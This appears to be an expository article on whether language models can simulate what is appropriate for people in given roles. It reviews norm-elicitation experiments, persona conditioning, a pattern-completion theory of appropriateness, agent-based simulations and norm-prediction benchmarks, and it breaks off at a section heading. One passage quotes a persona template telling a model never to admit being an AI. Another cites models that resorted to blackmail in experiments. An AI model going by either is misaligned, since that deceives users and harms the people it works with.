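# Whether large language models can simulate what is appropriate for a person in a given role

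## What it means for a language model to take on a role

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write in the voice of almost anyone, such as a judge, a junior employee or a resident of Japan. Researchers use these voices in place of people in surveys and simulated societies, and companies use them to build companions and game characters. Many of these uses assume that the model's judgements and conduct resemble those of the people it stands in for. This assumption is hard to check for social behaviour, because the same act can be appropriate for one person and not for another. For example, a shop's delivery team can appropriately ask for a customer's home address once the customer has paid for a parcel. If the shop's marketing team asks for the same address after the same purchase, the customer has good reason to refuse. *A Generative Model of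 Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) uses these two cases to illustrate that whether to share a piece of information depends on the activity and people's roles in it, not only on the information itself.

A role here is a social position, such as judge, nurse or employee, that comes with shared expectations. Appropriateness is how fitting people judge an action or feeling to be for a given person in a given situation. It comes in degrees. Krupka and Weber (2008) point out in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* that being five minutes late is a smaller fault when meeting friends at a bar than when attending a funeral. A social norm is a shared standard of conduct that people uphold by approving or disapproving of one another. It concerns what people ought to do, which may differ from what most people do.

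In *The logic of appropriateness*, the political scientists Johan Olsen and James March (2004) explain human action through norms and roles. They describe people as following rules that seem to them natural and rightful, and as trying to meet the obligations of a role or a membership. A person decides what to do by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. The buyer of the parcel would conclude that an order is waiting for dispatch, that they are a customer who cooperates with the people handling it, and that such customers supply an address. In the rival account, the logic of consequences, a person lists the options, estimates what each would bring and picks the best. March and Olsen (2005), in *Elaborating the “New Institutionalism”*, hold that the two logics coexist but leave open which prevails under what conditions.

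Researchers can also put the three questions to a language model without rewording them. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues ask a model the questions one at a time and include its first two answers when they ask the third. They do this as part of a theory that people, like language models, act by completing patterns.

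### Measuring appropriateness in people

Testing a model requires a human benchmark, a set of human answers to compare with the model's. Researchers usually get one by describing an act, asking many people how appropriate it is, and averaging their ratings. But respondents gain or lose nothing by their answers, and they may report their own preferences instead of the group's standard.

Krupka and Weber's remedy was to pay people for agreeing with each other. Their raters read about a situation and rate every act open to the person in it on a four-step scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. At the end, the experimenter draws one act at random and pays a bonus, $5 in the original study, to each rater whose rating of that act matches the most common one in the session. Raters have no other clue to how the rest will answer, so they rely on whatever standard they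 expect everyone to recognise. The scale has no neutral middle because raters could have settled on it without thinking about norms. Krupka and Weber score the four steps −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and average the scores across raters, which gives a number N(a) for every act a.

They tried the method on the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum with another player who has no say. In a giving version the dictator starts with $10 and may hand some over. In a taking version both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take. The same eleven final divisions are possible in both. Yet when the dictator ended with $6 and the other player with $4, 66 per cent of raters in the giving version called the act somewhat appropriate, while in the taking version the most common answer, at 49 per cent, was somewhat inappropriate. Krupka and Weber put the ratings into a simple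 model of choice:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the act brings, V is the value the person sets on that money, and γ is how much the person cares about norms. Keeping more than half is a bigger drop in appropriateness when it means taking, so the equation predicts more equal splits in the taking version. Other students then played for real money. Among dictators who kept at least half, 37 per cent split equally in the taking version, compared with 18 per cent in the giving version.

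Uninvolved onlookers can supply the ratings. *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2015) gave the rating task to dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties, and found much the same norms in all three groups. The choice of society can matter more. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) asked people born in the United States and people born elsewhere about tipping and punctuality, where norms differ between countries, and varied the group whose answers a rater had to match. In each case the method measures beliefs about what others think, so if a whole group misjudges its own opinion, the ratings will contain the misjudgement.

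The method can show that people judge the same action differently depending on who or what takes it. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) had a representative British sample of 1,153 people rate the appropriateness of all eleven ways of dividing £10. Half read that a participant made the division, and half that the participant had handed the decision to a language model. Each could earn £0.50 by matching the most common answer among people who had read the same version. Both groups rated the equal split most appropriate. But they rated the language model's division less appropriate than the person's in eight of the eleven cases, from giving nothing up to giving £7. The gap was largest when the recipient got £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and was 0.20 for the equal split.

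In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, the other player could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. Participants rated a model that refused on somebody's behalf much as they rated a person. People in these samples objected to a machine dividing the money but had little against it turning down a bad offer, so they objected to one role rather than to the technology itself. Both experiments concern what people expect of a language model that acts openly as a machine. In a simulation, by contrast, the model's answers should match those of human dictators, judges or nurses.

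### How a prompt gives a model a role

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Sampling repeatedly from these probabilities produces a passage. If the text begins with a description of a nurse on a night shift, the likely continuations are things such a nurse might say, because that is what tends to follow such descriptions in the human writing the model was trained on. The procedure itself contains no rules about characters. The description is called the persona, and role conditioning is the general name for changing a model's output by stating a role, identity or society in the prompt. A typical template, from *Persistent Personas?* (2025), instructs the model to embody a named role, draw on the experiences, beliefs and vocabulary of such a person, and never admit to being an AI, even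 if a user asks.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) gave an early account of chatbots as role-players in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compared the model to a performer in improvised theatre who has not settled on a part beforehand. At any moment, many characters fit the conversation so far, and each new line rules some of them out. They illustrated this with the game of Twenty Questions, in which a user asks the model to think of an object, questions it, and then has it generate its final answer several times. The model may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never fixed on one.

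A one-word role leaves the same sort of latitude. In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) argue that a label such as "caregiver" gives a model too little guidance on how to interpret a situation or settle a trade-off, and that a persona should also specify values, goals, responsibilities and limits. Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, but it identifies a practical risk that the model must fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

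One likely source is the character the model already has. Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about the raw text predictor, but the models people use have also gone through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with a settled character, helpful and even-tempered. A persona has to work on top of that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located the character within three open models. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five differently worded prompts per role. They then averaged the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, over each role's answers. This gave every role a position in a space of many dimensions, and they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most.

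That direction tracked how closely a role resembled the assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end and ghosts, bards and hermits towards the other, with the model's default character almost at the assistant extreme. The roles fell in nearly the same order in all three models (correlations above 0.92). When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. Debugger, lawyer and researcher all lie near the assistant, and the models usually played such roles while still identifying as an AI. This is a problem for simulating professional judgement, because in these roles it is hard to tell the professional from the assistant.

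Models do represent finer distinctions than this one. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found 75 social roles arranged in the activations by the scale at which they operate, from a worried parent up to a World Bank president. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) tested roles that are hard to tell apart, including a corporate lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. In two small models, each role had its own stable direction in the activations, and all 30 repeated measurements lay closest to their own role. Adding a role's direction when the prompt contained no persona raised the share of answers fully in role from 9 to 32 per cent in one model. In the other, the best gain was 7 points although the directions were just as stable, so a model can represent a role clearly while the role has little effect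 on its text.

### Five tests of faithfulness

Whether a model answers like a judge is too vague a question to settle with data. There are at least five narrower questions to ask instead, and a model can do well on some and badly on others.

1. The average. Taken over everyone, the model's mean answer should equal the human mean.
2. The spread within a group. Nurses disagree with one another, and simulated nurses should disagree about as much.
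3. The size of the differences between groups. Compression is the spread of the model's estimates across groups divided by the measured spread. Below 1, the model makes groups too similar.
4. The pattern of those differences. Pattern correlation is how well the model identifies which groups score higher and which lower, whatever the size of the differences.
5. The response to the role alone. If a researcher changes the role and leaves everything else in the prompt as it was, the answer should move in the direction and by the amount that people's answers move.

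An example shows how these can differ. Suppose people in three countries rate, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it is for an employee to correct the boss in a meeting, and two models estimate each country's mean rating.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Average | Compression | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 52 | 75 | 55 | | |
| Model A | 52 | 54 | 59 | 55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
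| Model B | 75 | 52 | 38 | 55 | 1.00 | −0.96 |

Both models get the average exactly right. Model A also ranks the countries correctly, with a pattern correlation close to perfect. But the standard deviation of its three estimates is 2.9 points, compared with 15.3 for the human data, a ratio of 0.19. Someone who relied on Model A would conclude that the three countries hardly differ. Model A's typical error is 10.7 points, little better than the 13.3 points from giving every country the overall average. The differences between Model B's estimates are exactly the right size, but it assigns the estimates to the wrong countries.

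Model A's failure is easier to repair than Model B's. If we know from other data how much countries usually differ, we can multiply Model A's deviations from the average by 5.2, which gives about 39, 50 and 76. Rescaling can't fix Model B unless it also reverses the ranking, and we would need the human answers to know that the ranking should be reversed.

The country means in the table don't cover the other two tests. Individual ratings within Country 1 might have a standard deviation of 24 points among people and 6 among Model A's simulated residents, and the means would not show this difference. They also don't show how ratings change when the person correcting the boss is an outside auditor, whose job is to find mistakes, instead of the employee. If that change raises people's average rating from 55 to 80 but Model A's only from 55 to 57, Model A has learned very little about roles, although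 it has learned something about countries.

Ebead and colleagues ran something close to this last test. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play a person with private data in a series of text conversations, and varied who asked for the data and whether anyone needed it. The model disclosed the data in every conversation with the rightful recipient, and withheld it in every conversation where nobody needed it and the asker had no relevant role. When someone did need the data but the wrong person asked for it, the model sometimes disclosed it, as if one person's need justified giving it to anyone. In one scenario of this type, a billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, and a fellow student asks for them. The scenarios differed in more than the asker's role, so the comparison is rougher than the test requires.

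### Judging what a role requires and acting as the role

People often know what is appropriate and do something else. Krupka and Weber's raters largely agreed that leaving the other player with nothing was very inappropriate, but about three in ten dictators did it anyway, in the giving version and in the taking version. A model's ratings of acts should therefore be tested against people's ratings, and its choices as a dictator against what dictators do. A model that always shares equally when playing a dictator is a bad simulation, even if people would rate its choices as appropriate.

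In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested role-play in six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through, turned the characters into personas, and had each model play out the rest. As the stories continued, they interviewed the characters about their knowledge, relations and values. For each consequential choice a character made, they asked the same model to choose again without the persona, given only the character's name, location and factual memories. Another model then rated how forcefully the character acted, on a five-step scale from giving way to using force, threats or deceit.

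In the interviews, the characters' answers matched their personas well, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100 that did not fall as the story went on. Depending on the model, 80 to 86 per cent of their choices were within the range the persona called for. But for about three choices in four, the model's choice was already in that range without the persona. The persona demonstrably moved the choice in the right direction in only 7 to 18 per cent of cases. These figures are lower limits, because the five-step scale is coarse and the memories left in the prompt still convey some of the character. Still, counting only the choices that fit the persona would greatly overstate its effect, since the model makes many of them by default.

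A character's interview score did not predict how much its persona influenced its choices. The correlation across characters ranged from −0.22 to 0.09, depending on the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a character named Isolde Varne puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. She affirmed this at every interview and scored 100. But when her persona called for force in the story, she drew back, as did the model without her persona. Across all six models, characters whose personas called for crossing a line did something milder in one case out of five.

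## The theory that people and language models both act by completing patterns

Despite failures like this one, there is a serious argument that language models should be good at judging what is appropriate. Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, published *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* in December 2024 and revised the theory in March 2026. They propose that a person decides what to do in much the same way as a language model continues a text. If they are right, a model trained on a society's writing has learned that society's norms from some of the same material as its members, and applies them by the same process.

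The 2024 version also had the practical aim of arguing against holding every AI system to one standard of conduct. A writing assistant for fantasy games, for example, may describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. But in a March 2025 talk on *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo said that the theory was mainly about humans. Its consequences for simulation depend on the further assumption that an existing language model is a reasonably accurate copy of what people in a society have learned.

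### From an observation to an action

The theory describes social life as if it were a text-based game. At each step a person receives an observation o and responds with an action a, both written in words. When everyone has acted, the situation changes and each person receives a new observation. Leibo and colleagues use language as a convenient way to describe how information moves through a mind, and do not think that people literally narrate their lives to themselves.

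Each person has a network p, which predicts the next word as a language model does, and a memory M, which stores past episodes as sentences. There is also a global workspace, a term from neuroscience for the information that many parts of the brain can use at once. At the start of a decision it contains only the observation. The person then adds short pieces of text, called assemblies and numbered z₁ to zₙ. Some come straight from memory, when the person searches M for whatever best matches the present contents of the workspace. Others are answers to questions:

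zₖ ~ p( · | φₖ(o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁))

The function φₖ turns everything in the workspace so far into a prompt, for example by adding the question "What kind of person is Alice?" The symbol ~ means that the network samples a continuation of that prompt. The continuation becomes the next assembly, so later questions can build on earlier answers. A final question produces the action:

a ~ p( · | φ(o, z₁, …, zₙ))

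The contents of the workspace, including the action, then go into memory, where they can affect later decisions.

In this scheme, the answers to March and Olsen's first two questions are assemblies, and the answer to the third is the action. A different list of questions produces a different kind of decision-maker. For example, if the person follows the steps of the logic of consequences instead, the same network behaves like the rational agent in an economics textbook.

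Leibo and colleagues illustrate the steps with a woman named Alice, who sees an apple and a banana on the table. Memories that she is hungry and that she likes apples come into her workspace. Given these, the likely next step is that she eats the apple, and the theory treats that prediction as her decision. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her a few minutes ago to save the apple for him, she becomes more likely to eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have the same effect, but it would also come up in many other situations involving apples, while Bob's request matters only in this one. If there were a plate on the table instead of the banana, Alice would not need to remember that plates are inedible, because her network already makes eating one very improbable.

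The 2024 text poses the question at one point as what Alice *will* do next and at another as what she *should* do. The example hides this difference because the two answers are the same for a hungry person with some fruit, but they differed for many of the dictators in Krupka and Weber's experiments. A network that has learned from human conduct might answer both questions well, but someone building an agent has to choose one, and that choice determines whether the agent behaves as people do or as they think people ought to.

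### Conventions, sanctions and norms

To explain why a whole society behaves alike, the theory starts from conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. In a thought experiment for identifying them, a fraction f of a person's memories of what others did in some situation is replaced with memories in which everybody did something else. If the new behaviour becomes more likely as f rises, the person is sensitive to convention. Researchers can easily do this to a simulated person, but not to a real one. The definition also explains why conventions are hard to change alone, since a driver who switches to the other side of the road adds only one precedent against millions.

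A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys approval or disapproval. Formally, it is information from other people that makes a previously likely act less likely than its alternative. It need not reach the person it concerns. If someone complains to a friend about the president's behavior, the president never hears it, but the friend learns something about how presidents should act. A reward in machine learning, by contrast, is a number that changes only the learner who receives it.

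On this account, a behaviour is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages its opposite, and the convention extends to strangers across a large group. Most people in a country may drink coffee at breakfast without it being a norm, as long as there is no convention of disapproving of tea. Leibo reserves the word "norm" for conduct among strangers. What is appropriate between friends or relatives depends on their history together, such as who paid for the last dinner.

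Norms of this kind can be explicit or implicit. An explicit norm is one that people can state, such as a law or a proverb. It is stored in memory as a sentence and affects a decision only when the person retrieves it into the workspace, so it works like an instruction in a prompt. An implicit norm, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, is one that people follow and recognise but cannot put into a rule. It is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Repetition can turn an explicit norm into an implicit one. Leibo and colleagues compare this to memory consolidation in the brain. Patients with damage to the hippocampus keep the memories they had already consolidated but cannot form lasting new ones.

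When an explicit norm and an implicit one conflict, the theory predicts that the implicit norm will guide behaviour. People can argue themselves out of a rule they are thinking about more easily than out of a habit. The 2026 version draws a parallel with language models, in which training a behaviour into the weights works more reliably than asking for it in the prompt. This is a problem for role conditioning, because the persona is in the prompt while the assistant's character is in the weights. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that a model will absorb the norms of its training and that a prompt will have trouble replacing them. It would predict Isolde Varne's retreat from force.

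### The five regularities

The theory tries to explain five features of appropriateness. It depends on context, including the culture and who is acting. It is also arbitrary, in that a society could have settled on something else, although people may care intensely about the result. Leibo and colleagues mention a group of religious dissenters who accepted persecution rather than change how many fingers they used to make the sign of the cross. Appropriate behaviour is mostly automatic, as when people lower their voices indoors. What counts as appropriate can change quickly. In one experiment, once a minority with its own convention grew past about 25 per cent of a group, everyone else adopted it. Finally, appropriateness depends on sanctioning, which follows its own cultural rules.

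In this formalism, behavior depends on context because the network produces each action from the contents of the workspace, which include everything the person has noticed about the situation and their answer to the question of who they are. If the text describes a judge instead of a litigant, the network computes its probabilities from different words, so nobody has to write a rule for judges.

This shows how conduct can vary with a role, but not which conduct goes with which role. That depends entirely on what the network has learned, and a network that had learned about judges only from inaccurate television shows would be just as sensitive to context as one that had learned from real courts. The theory's explanation of sanctioning is weaker still, because the theory already defines norms in terms of sanctioning. Its explanation of automaticity is more informative. It treats habitual acts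 as short, highly probable completions and deliberation as a long chain of completions, so a distracting task that keeps interrupting the workspace should disrupt deliberation but not habits.

Studies of split-brain patients, who have had their brain hemispheres disconnected to treat epilepsy, also provide some direct evidence that people complete patterns in this way. An experimenter can show the right hemisphere a reason to do something and the left hemisphere a different one. When the patient explains the action, the left hemisphere, which controls speech, produces a reason that fits what it saw, and the patient is typically confident of it. This is good evidence that people construct explanations from whatever information is at hand, but much weaker evidence that they choose their actions by the same process.

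### The quarrel with rational choice

Economists usually explain norm-following by including it among a person's preferences. In Krupka and Weber's equation, a person trades money against appropriateness. But the equation predicts nothing until somebody supplies the weight the person gives each, and it doesn't explain how the person came to have those weights.

Leibo and colleagues think that preferences themselves need explaining. Their example is a person with many happy memories of listening to sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of electronic dance music. When asked what kind of person they are, they infer from these memories that they prefer folk music, and so they choose it. In this example, the behaviour came before the preference. The same may be true of morals. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the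 other way round.

In this theory, rational calculation is something that people learn to do. If the workspace contains the statement that the goal of a game is to maximise r, a sufficiently capable network will continue with the action that maximises it. Pattern completion can therefore reproduce whatever a reward-based theory predicts. Leibo and colleagues accept that reward-based theories are also general enough to fit all the facts, so they argue for their own theory on the grounds that it is simpler. Both theories need a body of common sense, but theirs does not need a reward function.

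Defenders of rational choice can explain where preferences come from. In some models, a slow evolutionary process shapes the preferences that a fast learning process then uses. In others, the outcome of one game sets the payoffs of the next. Leibo and colleagues grant that these explanations succeed, but suspect they are like Ptolemy's epicycles, additions that save a theory by complicating it. They also concede that reward theories clearly explain what dopamine does in the brain, while their own theory has no immediate role for dopamine.

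A better reply is to question how they count assumptions. The pattern theory replaces the utility function with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, fitted to a vast record of human behaviour that already contains people's preferences. A utility function with a couple of parameters is at least easy to prove wrong. Krupka and Weber's predicted more equal splits in the taking version of their game, and could have been wrong. A network that behaves rationally, dutifully or foolishly depending on the wording of a question makes no definite prediction until someone fixes the wording. However, Krupka and Weber had to ask people how appropriate each act was, because they could not work out the norm from rational choice alone. The pattern theory is more useful for explaining where norms and tastes come from, and rational choice for predicting what happens when incentives change.

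### Building a society out of agents

The theory developed alongside Concordia, a library that Vezhnevets, Leibo and colleagues built for simulating groups of people with language models and described in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). A researcher starts with an idea about society, for example that gossip keeps people cooperative, and then writes the agents. Each agent has a store of memories and a list of questions to answer before it acts. The agents interact through a game master, a program modelled on the referee in a tabletop role-playing game, which determines what happens when an agent attempts something and what the others see of it. Ordinary code tracks quantities that the language model must not make up, such as how much money each agent has. The researcher adds up what all the agents did and compares it with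 a run in which one condition was different.

In his talk, Leibo showed part of a Concordia run set on a train. Charlie, who has murdered Victoria, goes to the lounge car for a drink. The software can display the whole prompt behind this decision. The prompt includes Charlie's justification of the murder (Victoria was a corrupt politician, and he did it for the country), which rests on a chain of text that goes back to his election as class president at age twelve. Later another passenger, Donald, tries to question Charlie and finds him drunk. No one scripted this consequence of his trip to the lounge car.

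Runs like this are convincing to read, which is a problem when researchers use them as evidence. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on such simulations relied mainly on believability, as judged by people or by other language models. It adds that a simulation can produce the right phenomenon by the wrong mechanism, and would then mislead anyone who used it to explore a new situation. *ABSClaw* (2026) describes validation and the link between individual behaviour and collective outcomes as problems that remain open in the field.

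A stricter approach is to rerun an experiment whose human results are known. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) did this with Concordia and GPT-4o in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*. In their first simulation, an onlooker sees someone keep $10, sharing none of it, and can pay $2 to take $6 from that person. A newcomer then decides how much money to entrust to the onlooker. In the original study, people entrusted more to onlookers who had punished. The simplest agents, which only summarised events and assessed the situation, punished every time. Giving the agents personas made some of them refrain, but the agents began to trust punishers more only when they also had to consider what kind of person their partner was.

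With both additions, the agents sent 50 per cent of their money to punishers and 41 per cent to others, while people sent 62 and 45 per cent. The agents, like people, sent more to punishers, but the difference was only a little over half as large. Their individual decisions also varied far less than people's, with standard deviations of 13 and 16 points, compared with 37 and 38.

The second simulation was a game in which groups of four contribute to a common fund. In some rounds players could gossip about one another, and in others they could also vote to exclude someone. The same agents reproduced three of the six effects found in people, but not the gradual fall in contributions that occurs when nobody can punish free riders. When Cross and colleagues had the agents also ask themselves which strategy would maximise their long-term earnings, they reproduced all the effects except one. Asking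 the agents about their emotions did not help.

This result fits both rational choice and the pattern theory, so it doesn't show which is right. An economist could say it supports rational choice, since the agents behaved like people only after they were told to maximise. A supporter of the pattern theory could answer that the theory includes maximising as a question that people have learned to ask. Cross and colleagues also chose their additions by checking which ones brought the agents closer to the known human results. They made a new prediction that 65 per cent of onlookers punish when others will know of it and 49 per cent when nobody will. Checking this prediction on people, which they had not yet done, would be a harder test.

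### Thirty simulated months of a technology forum

Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, compared a simulation with the real community it modelled, v/technology, a section of the Reddit-like site Voat. They used a platform called Y Social instead of Concordia. Their design explicitly follows the logic of appropriateness, giving agents personas and interests but no payoff to maximise. An active agent repeatedly chooses from a short menu that always includes doing nothing and two other actions, such as posting, commenting or reading.

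They ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. A classifier scored each text for toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Measure over 30 days | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Users active per day | 37 | 33 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Share of threads started by the top 1% of users (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
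| Densely connected core, as share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Connections with repeated interaction | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Mean toxicity of opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |

The first three measures agree within their margins of error. But Tomašević and colleagues had set the population, its turnover and the posting rates using ten other periods of the same forum, so the agreement mainly shows that the calibration worked. The close match in topics is also unsurprising, because the agents shared links from the real forum and drew their interests from a list of technology subjects.

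The simulation did worst on features that nobody had set in advance. On the real forum, a few dominant users started much of the discussion, and people returned to the same partners more often. Discussion was more spread out in the simulation. The simulated opening posts were also nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while the comments were about 15 per cent less toxic. People on a technology forum mostly post links civilly and then quarrel in the comments. The agents' comments were also more toxic than their posts, but by a smaller margin.

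Tomašević and colleagues attribute much of the structural mismatch to the agents' lack of memory. An agent saw at most three earlier items in a thread and retained nothing between actions, so it could not learn what the forum disapproved of. This limits the study as a test of the theory, which explains behavior mainly through precedent and remembered sanctions. The study also had no agents that followed some other rule, such as seeking reactions to their posts, so even a perfect match would not have shown that appropriateness was the cause.

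Tomašević and colleagues used an uncensored version of Mistral 24B because standard assistants are too polite and agreeable for a contentious forum. They also assigned each agent a level of toxicity. In a shorter test, neutral personas reduced mean toxicity by 47 per cent. The forum's toxicity came from these choices at least as much as from any norm the agents inferred from their surroundings.

### What the argument needs, and what would count against it

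The theory combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. One is that people act by completing patterns, and the other is that a current language model has learned roughly the same patterns as the people it is meant to simulate.

Even if people and language models both act by completing patterns, a model may not accurately predict what people consider appropriate. A person's network learns from life in a particular society, while a model's learns mostly from text. Implicit norms are the ones people cannot state, so writing may record them badly. People write down plenty of laws and proverbs, but few write down how far apart they stand from one another. Post-training then changes the model's weights for purposes unrelated to simulating people. A model could also predict norms accurately even if human minds work quite differently, just as a tide table gives the time of high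 water without explaining gravity. Anyone who wants to use a model in place of people needs its predictions to be accurate, and the theory can't establish that they are, only make it less surprising if they are.

One assumption of the theory bears on both claims. Leibo and colleagues suppose that adults who share a culture have very similar networks, and the 2026 version attributes the differences between them mainly to memories. If so, giving agents different memories should make their behaviour vary as much as people's does. But in the trust experiment by Cross and colleagues, agents with different personas varied less than half as much as people did. This seems to be common. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies of the question found less variance among simulated agents than in human populations. Perhaps a short persona contains too few memories, or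 perhaps people who share a culture differ more deeply than the theory allows. Giving agents much richer life histories would help to test this, because if the first explanation is right, most of the missing variation should return.

It is harder to say what would refute the account of human action. Its proponents grant that a reward-based theory can fit the same facts. They ask others to judge their theory by its usefulness and do not claim that it describes how humans really are. Still, it makes some definite predictions. Disapproval should change the behaviour of people who merely hear about it, so it would count against the theory if only those who had been sanctioned changed. Newcomers to an established group should take up its norms, and the group should keep those norms. The most damaging finding would be a reward signal in the brain that predicted people's choices even when their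 situation, their memories and their view of themselves stayed the same, because a theory without rewards would then be leaving out one of the causes.

The claim about language models is easier to test. If a model misjudged ordinary conduct in a society whose writing made up much of its training data, it would be a poor copy of what people there have learned, regardless of how they make decisions.

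## Everyday behaviour rated in the United States and in 90 societies

Language models learn mostly from English text, much of it American, so the United States is the obvious place to test them on everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, crying on a bus or reading in church. As the human benchmark, they used ratings from 555 Americans, who in January 2023 had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario received about 40 ratings. The scenarios don't specify who is laughing or reading, so the test doesn't measure how appropriateness depends on a person's role.

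Strimling and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating Americans would give each scenario, to two decimal places, and took the mean of five estimates. They then compared each model's average error with each participant's. A participant's error was the distance between that person's ratings and the group averages.

| Model | Participants with a larger error (estimates rounded) | Participants with a larger error (estimates with decimals) | Average error (rounded) | Average error (with decimals) |
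|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Participants could answer only in whole numbers, so rounding the models' estimates makes the comparison fairer. Before rounding, GPT-4.5 came closer to the average ratings than all 555 participants; after rounding, it came closer than 553 of them. GPT-5 was slightly better than GPT-4.5 at telling which acts Americans find more appropriate than others, explaining 91 per cent of the variation between scenarios compared with 89, but its estimates were on average further from the actual ratings.

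### Why the test is easier than it sounds

The participants were at a large disadvantage because they gave their own opinions, while the models predicted the average rating. If half the raters give an act 3 and the other half give it 7, the average is 5. Every rater misses it by 2 points, even those who know exactly how opinion divides, so a model that answers 5 is more accurate than all of them.

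The real ratings varied about this much. For the median scenario, the average of 40 ratings had a standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points between people (0.32 × √40). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person's rating is about 1.6 points from the average. A model that predicted the whole country's average exactly would still miss the survey averages by about 0.26, because 40 people are a small sample. GPT-4.5's error of 0.68 is much closer to 0.26 than to 1.6, so the model predicted the averages well. But it would probably have been more accurate than most participants even with an error twice as large.

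Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mainly report what they take the shared standard to be, and only secondarily their own taste. The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further in *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), describing the comparison as rigged in favour of humans because human answers define what counts as correct. This is true for people as a group, but it hardly helps any individual, because each rater contributes only about a fortieth of an average. Häggström also warns against taking the result as evidence of good conduct. Models that have resorted to blackmail in experiments could surely have identified blackmail as a breach of a norm.

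*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving 320 people and six models the same task, using the same 555 scenarios. The models were still clearly more accurate than the average person. This was partly because people often chose an extreme of the scale, judging an act simply right or wrong, even though the question asked for a population average.

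### Models make the same mistakes

Models tend to err in the same direction. In the 2025 study, all four rated kissing at the movies too high, by 1.5 to 3.0 points, and mumbling at the movies too low, by 2.1 to 3.0 points. Strimling and colleagues suggest that fiction overrepresents kissing in cinemas, and that mumbling has a bad reputation although it is the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the models also rated reading in church too low. The models may have treated it as a private activity that disturbs the service, while the raters thought of reading hymns and scripture.

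Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Some of this correlation comes from sampling error in the human averages, which affects every model alike, but by a rough calculation that would produce a correlation of only about 0.1.

Shared errors limit what a researcher can gain by asking several models. If k estimates have errors of typical size σ, and any two of these errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

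σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The average correlation between the four models' errors is 0.49. Averaging four such models therefore reduces the typical error by about 21 per cent, and adding more models of the same kind would reduce it by at most 30 per cent in total. Averaging the ratings of four people whose errors were independent would reduce the typical error by half, and averaging those of 25 such people would reduce it by 80 per cent.

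In the follow-up study, combining estimates greatly improved accuracy for people but improved it very little for models, because people's errors mostly differ from one person to the next. Groups that mixed people and models did substantially better than either alone. For someone who already has one good model, adding a small panel of people would probably help more than adding a second model.

The size of some errors also suggests that the models had not memorised the human averages during training. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, while the human average was 7.72. Memorisation was a concern because Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) had already published an analysis of what appear to be the same ratings, in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*.

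### From one society to ninety

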